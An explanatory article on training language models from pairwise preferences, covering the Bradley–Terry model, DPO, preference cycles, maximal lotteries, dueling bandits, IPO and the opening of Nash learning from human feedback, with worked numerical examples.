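# Training language models on general preferences instead of scalar rewards

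## Scalar rewards, general preferences and majority cycles

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. Its developers then adjust it so that people find its answers more useful. Much of this later training uses comparisons, in which a rater (a person, or another model standing in for one) reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these picks to derive a reward, a single number for each response, and train the model to write responses with high rewards. When developers train on general preferences instead, they skip the reward and train the model to win such comparisons against whatever a rival model might write.

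Training on general preferences instead of scalar rewards makes little difference when one scale of quality explains everybody's choices. It matters when preferences form a cycle, with A usually beating B, B usually beating C and C usually beating A, because no set of scalar rewards can represent a cycle. "Best" then needs another definition. Most of this work defines the best policy as one that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy, and allows that policy to be randomized. This definition comes from game theory, by way of voting theory in the 1960s.

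*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from comparisons to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, now often cited as the start of RLHF, still used the older name. Most later work learned a reward from the comparisons, because developers can fit a reward with ordinary supervised learning, test it on its own, and then use it to score new responses that no human has labelled.

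### From comparisons to a reward

A policy π is the language model treated as a probability distribution, where π(y | x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, a model that already behaves acceptably. Developers sample pairs of responses, often from π_ref, and store each comparison as a prompt, a winner y_w and a loser y_l.

Getting from winners and losers to numbers takes an assumption about how the numbers produce the choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper:

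P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The left side is the probability that a rater picks y over y', and σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. To estimate r, developers use a neural network that takes a prompt and one response and outputs a number. They train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

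The policy comes next. Developers look for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that π writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability on responses that π_ref hardly ever writes. The weight τ sets the price of leaving (many papers write β for it, and some use β for 1/τ). The penalty has two jobs. The reward is only trustworthy on text like the text in its training data, and without some restraint the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

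This objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. For a single prompt, the objective works out to τ log Z(x) − τ KL(π ‖ π\*), and the second term vanishes exactly when π equals π\*. So training reweights the reference policy. Two responses that π_ref writes equally often, with rewards 0.5 apart, end up in a ratio of 1.65 to 1 when τ is 1, and of about 148 to 1 when τ is 0.1. The formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) sums over every response the model could possibly write. Developers therefore approach the solution by reinforcement learning, typically with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

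A popular shortcut is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, obtained by reading the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives r(x, y) = τ log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so the awkward Z(x) cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

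−log σ( τ log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − τ log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Each step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with larger changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The ratios and τ keep the policy close to π_ref, so the loss has no separate penalty term. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO for summarisation and single-turn dialogue, and much simpler to run. DPO removes the reward network but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, since the log-ratio of the two policies still assigns each response a single numerical score.

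### How consistent raters produce a cycle

A general preference model makes no such assumption. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defines P(y ≻ y' | x) as a number between 0 and 1, which one can think of as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. The only condition is antisymmetry, meaning that P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y | x), so any response ties with itself at 0.5. In practice, the model is either a network that reads both responses together and learns to predict the rater's choice, or a language model prompted to say which response is better. Like a reward model, it can evaluate new responses without a human rater.

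For policies, P(π ≻ π') is the win rate of π against π', which is the average of P(y ≻ y' | x) when π generates y and π' generates y'. Every Bradley–Terry model is a preference function, but many preference functions are not Bradley–Terry models, the clearest examples being those with cycles.

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each ranking behind them is consistent. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a professor whose student offers her two meeting places at a time, and who always picks the nearer one. She teaches in three different buildings over the week. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C from the first building, B, C, A from the second, and C, A, B from the third. The student finds that she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. He starts to doubt her rationality, although she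 ranked the places sensibly on each day. If three equal groups of raters held these three rankings, a majority would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is the paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century.

Researchers disagree about whether individuals also have circular preferences. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky as evidence that they do. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed data from Tversky's experiment and more than 20 other studies, and found violations of their test for consistent preferences about as often as chance alone would produce them. The case for general preferences doesn't depend on Tversky's result, because developers pool the preferences of many raters, and pooling can produce cycles even when each rater is consistent.

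Pooling has a limit, though. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Across any population of consistent raters, then, the three probabilities add up to at most 2. (Regenwetter and colleagues use an equivalent inequality as their test.) A learned preference model is under no such constraint, since nothing in its training forces its outputs to match any population of rankings. Take one that gives these probabilities for three responses to the same prompt:

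| | against A | against B | against C | average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.567 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.433 |

A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.8, and C beats A with probability 0.6. These probabilities add up to 2.2, so consistent raters alone could not have produced them. They are a little extreme, but they make the arithmetic easy, and it matters that they are not all equal.

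### What a fitted reward makes of the cycle

A reward that agreed with the table would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The fitting procedure still returns a reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes that reward for the case where comparisons are unlimited and each response can take any reward. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, so each response's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. Because the predicted average rises with the reward, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average win rates. The Borda count, another 18th-century voting rule, ranks candidates the same way.

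With evenly sampled pairs, the order is therefore A, B, C, as in the last column of the table. Solving the balance equations gives rewards of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. The fitted model then gives A a 57 per cent chance of beating B, and B the same chance of beating C, when the true figure for both is 80. It gives A a 63 per cent chance of beating C, when the true figure is 40, so it gets the direction of that preference wrong.

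Optimising the penalised objective carries the mistake over to the policy. If π_ref generates the three responses equally often and τ is 0.1, the optimal policy answers A about 93 per cent of the time. A policy that always answers C beats it in about 57 per cent of comparisons, and this rises towards 60 per cent as τ approaches zero.

Choosing A can be reasonable. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers with broad acceptance over answers with a narrow majority behind them, which is often what one wants from a compromise. A is also the safest single answer here, because its lowest win rate against another answer is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for both B and C. The bigger problem is that the ranking depends on the mix of responses in the comparison data, which has nothing to do with anybody's preferences. Suppose the pairwise probabilities stay the same, but 60 per cent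 of the sampled responses are C, and A and B make up 20 per cent each. The average win rates become 0.50 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.46 for C, so B now has the highest reward. If 80 per cent are A and the rest are split evenly, C has the highest reward.

Munos and colleagues argue more generally that a reward is an implicit comparison with the responses in its training data, while a pairwise model takes both responses as input and needs no others for comparison. Their claim assumes unlimited data. In practice, a preference model will still predict less accurately on pairs unlike those it was trained on.

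Labelling practice can also change the outcome. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace the raters' split votes with a single majority label before fitting the reward. The reward then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. In the example, each response wins one contest, so all three get the same reward and there is no training signal.

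### A lottery that no rival beats

Every answer in the example loses to another one. The older response to this problem is to choose among the answers by lottery. Germain Kreweras, a French mathematician, proposed in 1965 that voters facing a cycle should pick the winner at random, with the odds set so that no other choice beats the lottery on average. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, worked out the idea in more detail, using paired votes to build a lottery "socially as preferred as every other lottery". Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, call the result a maximal lottery and show that two consistency axioms single it out. They also list economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists who later rediscovered it or something close to it.

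We can see why such a lottery always exists by treating the comparison as a game between two players. The first player chooses a policy π and the second chooses a policy π'. The first receives P(π ≻ π') and the second receives P(π' ≻ π), which is 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The payoffs always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

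Let v be the best win rate the first player can guarantee against any opponent:

v = max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

The players have the same options and payoffs, so the second can also guarantee v. When the players can randomise over finitely many options, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that the two guarantees add up to the total payoff of 1, so v is one half. Some policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy, and the game is at equilibrium when both players use it. This policy is called the Nash policy, maximal lottery, minimax winner or von Neumann winner.

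For the three responses, let a, b and c be the probabilities of answering A, B and C. Measuring each contest as a surplus over one half, the policy has to break even against all three fixed opponents:

- against A: −0.3b + 0.1c = 0, so c = 3b
- against B: 0.3a − 0.3c = 0, so a = c
- against C: −0.1a + 0.3b = 0, so a = 3b

The probabilities must add up to 1, so a = 3/7, b = 1/7 and c = 3/7. These weights guarantee a win rate of 0.5, up from 0.4 with A alone. C gets as much weight as A despite having the worst average win rate, because in a three-way cycle each response's weight is proportional to how lopsided the contest between the other two is. B is included to counter C, and it gets little weight because C beats A only narrowly.

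Kreweras counted only which response won each majority contest, not the margin, which would give each response a probability of one third. Fishburn's version can be used with or without margins. The choice matters because, under the probabilities in the table, a rival that always answers A beats the one-third lottery 56.7 per cent of the time.

If one response beats every other, the Nash policy always gives that response. The same holds when preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, and Swamy and colleagues note that the Nash policy is then the best policy for the underlying reward. This requires a policy that can put all its probability on the best response. Munos and colleagues point out that otherwise the policy with the highest average reward can lose more comparisons than it wins, even when Bradley–Terry holds perfectly. A win rate measures how often a policy comes out ahead and ignores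 the size of the gap in reward. Suppose only two policies are available. One always writes a response with reward 1. The other writes a response with reward 10 three times in ten and one with reward 0 the rest of the time. The second has the higher average reward, 3 against 1, but the first wins about 51 per cent of their comparisons.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium responds less abruptly to small changes in a divided population. In their example, three types of rater in nearly equal numbers produce a preference cycle among three responses. If one type goes from very slightly rarer than the others to very slightly more common, a different response has the highest reward. A policy that simply maximises reward then switches from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium stays close to one third each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to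 RLHF as developers practise it, with a KL penalty. The penalty makes the optimal policy a smooth function of the reward, although a very steep one when τ is small.

### Dueling bandits

Computer scientists came to the same lottery through search engines. A click says little about how good a page of results is in absolute terms. If the engine mixes the results of two ranking methods on one page, however, the clicks show which method the user liked better. Yue and colleagues turned this into the dueling-bandits problem in 2009: a learner repeatedly picks two actions, watches a noisy duel between them and finds out only which one won. ("Bandit" is the field's word for problems in which a learner discovers what an action is worth only by trying it.)

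Most of the early work assumed that some action beats all the others. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped this assumption, partly because such winners quickly became rare in web-search data as more ranking methods were compared. They used the randomised winner instead, and named it after von Neumann. They score a duel +1 or −1, so each entry P in the table above becomes 2P − 1 in their matrix, and the three contests have values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Among more than a million matrices sampled from the search data, none needed a winning lottery over more than five ranking methods, and the vast majority needed one or three.

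Dudík and colleagues' work is close to language models because its duels are contextual. Before each duel the learner sees some context, such as facts about the user, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for each context. Dudík and colleagues compare whole policies by drawing a context at random, letting both policies act on it, and comparing the two actions. If the contexts are prompts and the actions are responses, the probability that one policy beats the other is the same P(π ≻ π') as before. Their winner is a lottery over policies, each of which may be deterministic. A language model already randomises over its responses, so a single policy can replace the whole lottery.

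To find the winner, Dudík and colleagues run two copies of a learning algorithm against each other. In each round, both copies pick an action, the two actions are compared in a duel, and one copy receives the outcome as its reward while the other receives the negative. The algorithm guarantees that over many rounds each copy does almost as well as the best fixed policy would have done against the same opponent. When both sides of a constant-sum game have this guarantee, their average play approaches an equilibrium. The method needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies, so it is impractical for anything as large as a language model. Dudík and colleagues also give two algorithms whose time and memory grow only with the logarithm of that number, if the learner has a routine for solving classification problems over the policies.

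The DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues mentions the von Neumann winner in its review of earlier research. It notes that a dueling bandit gets new labels as it learns, while developers who train language models from preferences typically start from a fixed batch of comparisons collected beforehand.

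## 2023: maximising the win rate against a fixed opponent

The Nash policy has to win at least half the time against every possible policy. A more modest goal is to beat one particular opponent, and the obvious choice is the behaviour policy μ, which produced the responses in the comparison dataset. It might be the reference policy, an older model or a mixture of several models, and it stays the same throughout training.

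A team at Google DeepMind built a general objective on this idea in October 2023. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that RLHF assumes both that scores can stand in for pairwise preferences and that a reward model fitted to old responses stays accurate on the new ones the policy writes. DPO has no reward model, so it avoids the problem with new responses, but it still relies on scores. Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both assumptions. Their objective, Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO), looks for the policy that maximises

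E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y' | x))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π writes y and μ writes y'. Ψ can be any function that never decreases as the probability of winning goes up. It sets how much each gain in that probability is worth. Everything below holds for each prompt separately, so x can be left out.

Because μ is fixed, averaging Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) over the opponent's responses leaves a single number for each y. Call it g(y). The objective then has the same form as the penalised reward objective, with g in place of the reward, and so it has the same kind of solution:

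π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ)

To recover RLHF, take Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of winning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, P(y ≻ y') is σ(r(y) − r(y')). The log-odds function is the inverse of σ, so Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) is simply r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over y' gives

g(y) = r(y) − E[r(y')]

The last term is the same for every y, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This leaves the RLHF solution for the reward r, which is also the DPO solution. So under Bradley–Terry, both methods implicitly maximise the average log-odds of beating μ.

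Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF still share an optimum when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as some finite reward fits the data best. But that reward need not equal the average log-odds. In the three-response example from the previous section, the average log-odds against a uniform μ are 0.33, 0 and −0.33 for A, B and C, while the fitted rewards are 0.27, 0 and −0.27.

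Log-odds are also a strange objective to maximise. Raising a win probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the log-odds as much as raising it from 50 to about 91 per cent, although few users would notice the first improvement.

### Why the KL penalty fails when one response always wins

Suppose that raters always prefer y to y'. Bradley–Terry can give this preference a probability of 1 only if the gap r(y) − r(y') is infinite. The optimal policy's odds of writing y' instead of y are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(−gap/τ), which is zero when the gap is infinite. The optimal policy therefore never writes y', however large the penalty coefficient τ is.

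Real preferences are seldom unanimous, but small samples of them often are. If 80 per cent of people prefer y, three independent raters will all pick it about half the time, and a single rater is unanimous by definition. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that the vast majority of preference datasets either use one rater or release only the combined choice. They also work out what perfect training would do with the true proportions. If a share α of raters prefers y, and Bradley–Terry holds, the optimum multiplies the reference odds by

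(α / (1 − α))^(1/τ)

With α = 0.8 and τ = 0.1, this is 4 to the tenth power, or about a million. With α = 1, it is infinite. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a preference that is certain with a pair that has only one label, since the second case needs more labels. The DPO loss is the same in both cases. On a pair that appears once, the loss keeps falling as the policy moves probability from the loser to the winner, and it has no minimum.

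Standard RLHF has the same problem in theory. According to Azar and colleagues, it doesn't appear in practice because the reward model fits the data imperfectly. The network never outputs an infinite reward, and developers usually regularise it to keep its outputs moderate. If the fitted reward gap is 3, for example, the optimal odds at τ = 1 are about 20 to 1, and a larger τ brings them closer to the reference odds. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

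How much harm the infinite optimum does depends on how far training goes. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help, and Chen and colleagues found that trained models remain a long way from the optimum. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model trained with DPO, gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one for 42 per cent of the pairs in one validation set. Perfect training would have reached about 99 per cent at the median of the τ values Chen and colleagues tried. When the reference model ranked two responses in the wrong order, DPO rarely corrected it. The infinite optimum is a real flaw in the objective, but it poorly describes a large network after a normal training run.

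### Deriving identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues' remedy is to choose a Ψ that can't become infinite. The simplest is the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The objective becomes the win rate against μ, minus the penalty:

P(π ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is identity preference optimisation (IPO). Let w(y) be P(y ≻ μ), the chance that y beats a response drawn from μ. The solution is the same as before with g = w:

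π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/τ)

Since w lies between 0 and 1, the penalty always has some effect. The ratio of two responses' probabilities can be at most exp(1/τ) times their ratio under π_ref.

One could estimate w and run reinforcement learning on it, but that would bring back the machinery that DPO removed. As in DPO, the way around this is to look at pairs. For any policy π, define the log-ratio

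h(y, y') = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y')/π_ref(y'))

which measures how far π has shifted the balance between two responses. Taking logs in the solution and subtracting removes the normalising constant, so the optimal policy satisfies, for every pair,

h(y, y') = (w(y) − w(y')) / τ

We can turn these equations into a loss by squaring the difference between the two sides and averaging over pairs from μ. The loss is zero at π\*, and Azar and colleagues prove that it has no other minimum if μ and π_ref can produce the same set of responses. The loss is a bowl-shaped quadratic function of the policy's logits (the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities). It is flat in only one direction, adding the same constant to every logit, which doesn't change the policy.

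The remaining difficulty is that w(y), the average win rate of y against μ, is unknown. A dataset has only one label I for each pair, which is 1 if the rater picked y and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues show that one can still replace w(y) − w(y') with I in the loss. This is surprising because the label for a given pair averages P(y ≻ y'), which generally differs from w(y) − w(y'). The two losses agree only after averaging over all pairs.

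To see why, write f(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h(y, y') = f(y) − f(y'). When we expand the two squares, the h² terms are identical and the terms without h don't depend on the policy. Only the products of h with the target can differ. With the true win rates, the average product is

E[(f(y) − f(y'))(w(y) − w(y'))] = E[f(y)(2w(y) − 1)]

because y and y' are independent draws from μ, and μ wins half its comparisons against itself. With the label, f(y) multiplies I, which averages w(y) over the possible opponents of y. Likewise f(y') multiplies I, which averages 1 − w(y') over the possible opponents of y'. The result is

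E[f(y)w(y)] − E[f(y')(1 − w(y'))] = E[f(y)(2w(y) − 1)]

which is the same. Each response meets a random opponent in the dataset, so summing over the dataset does the averaging that w would have done. This is why one label per pair is enough.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) stresses that this match depends on using the win rate as the reward and doesn't generally hold for other rewards. Log-odds are one example, since the log-odds of a single 0 or 1 are infinite.

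Finally, each stored comparison can count twice, once as (winner, loser) with label 1 and once as (loser, winner) with label 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + constant

where h is now h(y_w, y_l). The IPO loss is therefore

(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²

Training moves the log-ratio of winner to loser towards a fixed target of 1/(2τ), which is 5 when τ is 0.1 and 0.5 when τ is 1. If the log-ratio overshoots, the loss pulls it back, which DPO's never does. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, use an equivalent form in their code that makes this easier to see:

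−log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) + τ · h(y_w, y_l)²

The first term pushes the two responses apart with constant force. The second pulls them back harder the further they have moved from π_ref.

Suppose there are two responses, one is always preferred to the other, and μ and π_ref are uniform. The winner beats μ three times in four, because it always beats the loser and ties with itself, and the loser beats μ one time in four. The gap in w is 0.5, so the winner gets a probability of σ(5), or 0.993, at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10 it gets 0.512, slightly more than the 0.5 it has under π_ref. The table gives the winner's probability for other strengths of preference, and the log-odds columns show the shared optimum of RLHF and DPO.

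| P(y ≻ y') | log-odds, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 1 | log-odds, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.983 | 0.731 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.574 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.620 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.993 |

The table also shows that the same τ has different effects in the two methods. Near an even split, log-odds change about four times as fast as probabilities, so IPO at a given τ regularises about as strongly as DPO at four times that τ. This is partly why IPO looks more strongly regularised in comparisons at equal τ. Rescaling τ can't remove the difference in the last row, where the log-odds optimum is 1 whatever the value of τ.

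### From three actions to language models

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four actions and no prompt. In the main one, the dataset had three comparisons: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained a softmax policy for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing a, whatever the value of τ. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as τ increased. One can calculate by hand that the IPO loss on these three comparisons is lowest when the log-ratio of the probabilities of neighbouring actions is 1/(3τ). That gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at τ = 0.1.

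Another experiment included an action, c, that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove its probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on τ. They argue that this case matters more in practice because, in a large space of responses, most will appear once or not at all, and many will have no recorded win. Their argument holds for a response that has lost a comparison. However, the dataset they print for this experiment contains only a win for a over b and a win for b over a. Neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss has a gradient with respect to the score of an action that appears in no comparison, so the printed dataset is probably missing a comparison that c lost.

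Their last test used four actions with a cycle among the first three. The fourth action beat each of the others 75 per cent of the time. The first beat the second 99 per cent of the time but usually lost to the third. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth action and DPO the first. Azar and colleagues attributed this to the effect of the 99 per cent preference on DPO, but the objectives alone can't explain it. When both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ and π_ref is uniform, DPO's fitted Bradley–Terry reward and IPO both rank responses by their win rates against μ, though the two methods push responses apart by different amounts. Under uniform sampling the fourth action has a win rate of 0.69 and the first 0.50, so the exact DPO optimum also favours the fourth. The disagreement more likely came from the particular comparisons sampled, or from the optimisation.

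That may be why IPO has made little difference to language models. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses that train on a fixed set of comparisons, tuning each over at least six penalty settings and four learning rates. On summaries of Reddit posts by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4o as the judge, IPO won 91.4 per cent of its comparisons with the reference summaries and DPO won 91.2 per cent. On general instructions, IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark for one model, Mistral 7B. It didn't lead on the ArenaHard benchmark for the same model, and another loss did best overall on Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that, after tuning, the methods do about as well as DPO or worse. The clearer difference on the larger models was that losses that score each response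 separately did worse than those that compare the winner with the loser, as IPO and DPO both do. *ConfPO* (2025), summing up earlier work, lists IPO among many variants with no consistent advantage over DPO.

The finite target also does not prevent over-optimisation, in which responses get worse as training moves the policy further from π_ref. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation consistently with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a typical pattern in which performance rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows.

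The IPO loss constrains the ratio between the probabilities of two responses in the dataset, which is a weaker condition than keeping the whole policy near π_ref. In their appendix, Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, where π_ref is uniform and μ produces only the first two. The loss fixes the ratio between those two but doesn't constrain the third, so a policy that writes the third response 90 per cent of the time can have the lowest possible loss. Calandriello and colleagues make the same point about language models, where a policy can fit the comparisons well and still write bad responses that aren't in the data.

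Calandriello and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes several of IPO's inventors, also tested the penalty itself, on news summarisation with a 770-million-parameter model. They mainly used online versions of the losses, which train on the model's own fresh samples. IPO and DPO behaved similarly at small τ, but IPO's score fell much faster as τ grew. The team took this as confirmation that IPO regularises more strongly. Part of the gap comes from the difference in scale between the two methods. Of the five values tried, the best were τ = 1 for IPO and τ = 5 for DPO, which fits that explanation. The offline versions of both losses did much worse than the online ones, but the team says its set-up strongly favoured online training because the starting model could already write good summaries.

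Other methods have also used IPO as a component. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses separate comparisons for quality and for cost, which can stand for harmfulness. The aim is to maximise the probability of winning on quality while limiting the probability of being judged more costly. The method first trains a policy on the quality comparisons, then uses that policy to supply the quality information in a second squared loss that also includes cost. Wei, Guo and colleagues prove bounds on how much errors in the learned preferences can affect the final policy, and report a good trade-off between quality and cost on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

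### The data distribution is the opponent

IPO drops the Bradley–Terry model but still uses a scalar reward. With μ fixed, w(y) is one number per response, and the optimal policy is the one RLHF would produce with w as the reward. Like the fitted reward, w can't represent a preference cycle.

In the three-response example, with uniform μ and π_ref and τ = 0.1, IPO answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.563, 0.289 and 0.148. The policy trained on the fitted reward has the same order but answers A 93 per cent of the time. In both cases, the order depends on the mix of responses in the data. If 80 per cent are C and 10 per cent each are A and B, the win rates of A, B and C against μ are 0.45, 0.71 and 0.48, and the optimal probabilities become roughly 0.063, 0.851 and 0.085. B now gets most of the probability because it usually beats C, but a policy that always answers A would beat this one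 in about 75 per cent of comparisons.

This problem can also arise without a cycle. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that for any fixed μ that covers all the responses, there are preferences under which one response beats every other but IPO ranks another above it. In their example with μ uniform over three responses, the first beats each of the others 58 per cent of the time, and the second beats the third 92 per cent of the time. The win rates against μ are 0.56 for the first and 0.61 for the second. IPO gives the second response the higher probability because it beats the third by a wide margin, even though it loses most of its comparisons with the first.

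The choice of data can move a response many places in the ranking. Chen and colleagues construct preferences with a clear order from best to worst, in which changing μ can put the best response in any position except last. The best response beats each of the others only narrowly, while every other response almost always beats those below it. If nearly all the data come from the worst response, the responses in between beat it almost every time, so the best response, which beats it only narrowly, drops to second from last. For some other ordered preferences, no μ that covers all the responses gives the right order.

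IPO always ranks responses correctly when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this. Even then, μ affects how strongly IPO favours the better responses. Suppose three responses have Bradley–Terry rewards of 2, 1 and −2, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform π_ref. If almost all the data come from the worst response, both of the good ones win more than 95 per cent of the time, and IPO makes the best only 1.3 times as likely as the second best. If the data come almost entirely from the two good responses, IPO makes the best about 10 times as likely as the second best. The log-odds objective gives the same ratio in both cases, because under Bradley–Terry its optimum doesn't depend on μ. Replacing log-odds with probabilities makes the penalty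 work again, but also makes the optimum depend on μ.

One possible fix is to choose a better μ. Chen and colleagues show that if one response beats all the others, some μ will make IPO rank it first. Their proof draws most of the data from that response, which ties with itself while every other response loses to it. In practice, one would have to estimate the preferences before knowing what to sample, and in a cycle no response beats all the others. Even the Nash policy, which seems the best candidate for μ in that case, doesn't help. In the running example, it answers A, B and C with probabilities of 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7, and each response wins exactly half the time against it. The three values of w are therefore equal and IPO's optimal policy is π_ref, so training on comparisons among the Nash policy's own responses would leave the model where it started.

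## Late 2023: the KL-regularised preference game and Nash-MD

IPO's result depends on the data because its opponent never changes. In December 2023, Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including all of IPO's inventors, introduced Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which lets the opponent change too. Developers train a general preference model much as they would a reward model, then look for the Nash policy, whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. Munos and colleagues added a KL penalty on both players and developed Nash-MD, an algorithm whose latest policy provably approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game.

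### A penalty for both players

The penalised game has the payoff

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τKL(π ‖ π_ref) + τKL(π' ‖ π_ref)

Each player's payoff falls with its own distance from the reference policy and rises with the other player's distance. A player can't influence the other's distance, so the last term doesn't affect its choice of policy. The term is there so that P_τ(π ≻ π') and P_τ(π' ≻ π) still add up to 1, although either can now be negative or greater than 1.

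Write π\* for a policy that both players use at equilibrium, and suppose the second player has settled on it. The first player then maximises P(π ≻ π\*) − τKL(π ‖ π_ref), which is IPO's objective with π\* in place of the behaviour policy μ. We already know the solution of that problem. At equilibrium the best reply to π\* has to be π\* itself, so

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π\*)/τ)

This formula looks like the earlier solutions, but π\* now appears on both sides, so we can use it to check a candidate but need an iterative algorithm to find one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) identifies π\* as a quantal response equilibrium. Economists use this concept, introduced in 1995, to describe players who choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

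Why is there only one such policy? With the opponent fixed at π\*, the penalised objective equals a constant minus τKL(π ‖ π\*), by the same short calculation that gave the RLHF solution. A player who switches from π\* to some other π therefore loses exactly that amount:

P_τ(π\* ≻ π) = 1/2 + τKL(π ‖ π\*)

Two different policies cannot both be equilibria, because each would then have a payoff above one half against the other, and the two payoffs add up to 1. Munos and colleagues reach the same conclusion through a 1965 theorem by J. B. Rosen, and their calculation also works because the preference terms cancel, leaving only KL terms. A minimax theorem guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists, because each player's payoff is a concave function of its own policy.

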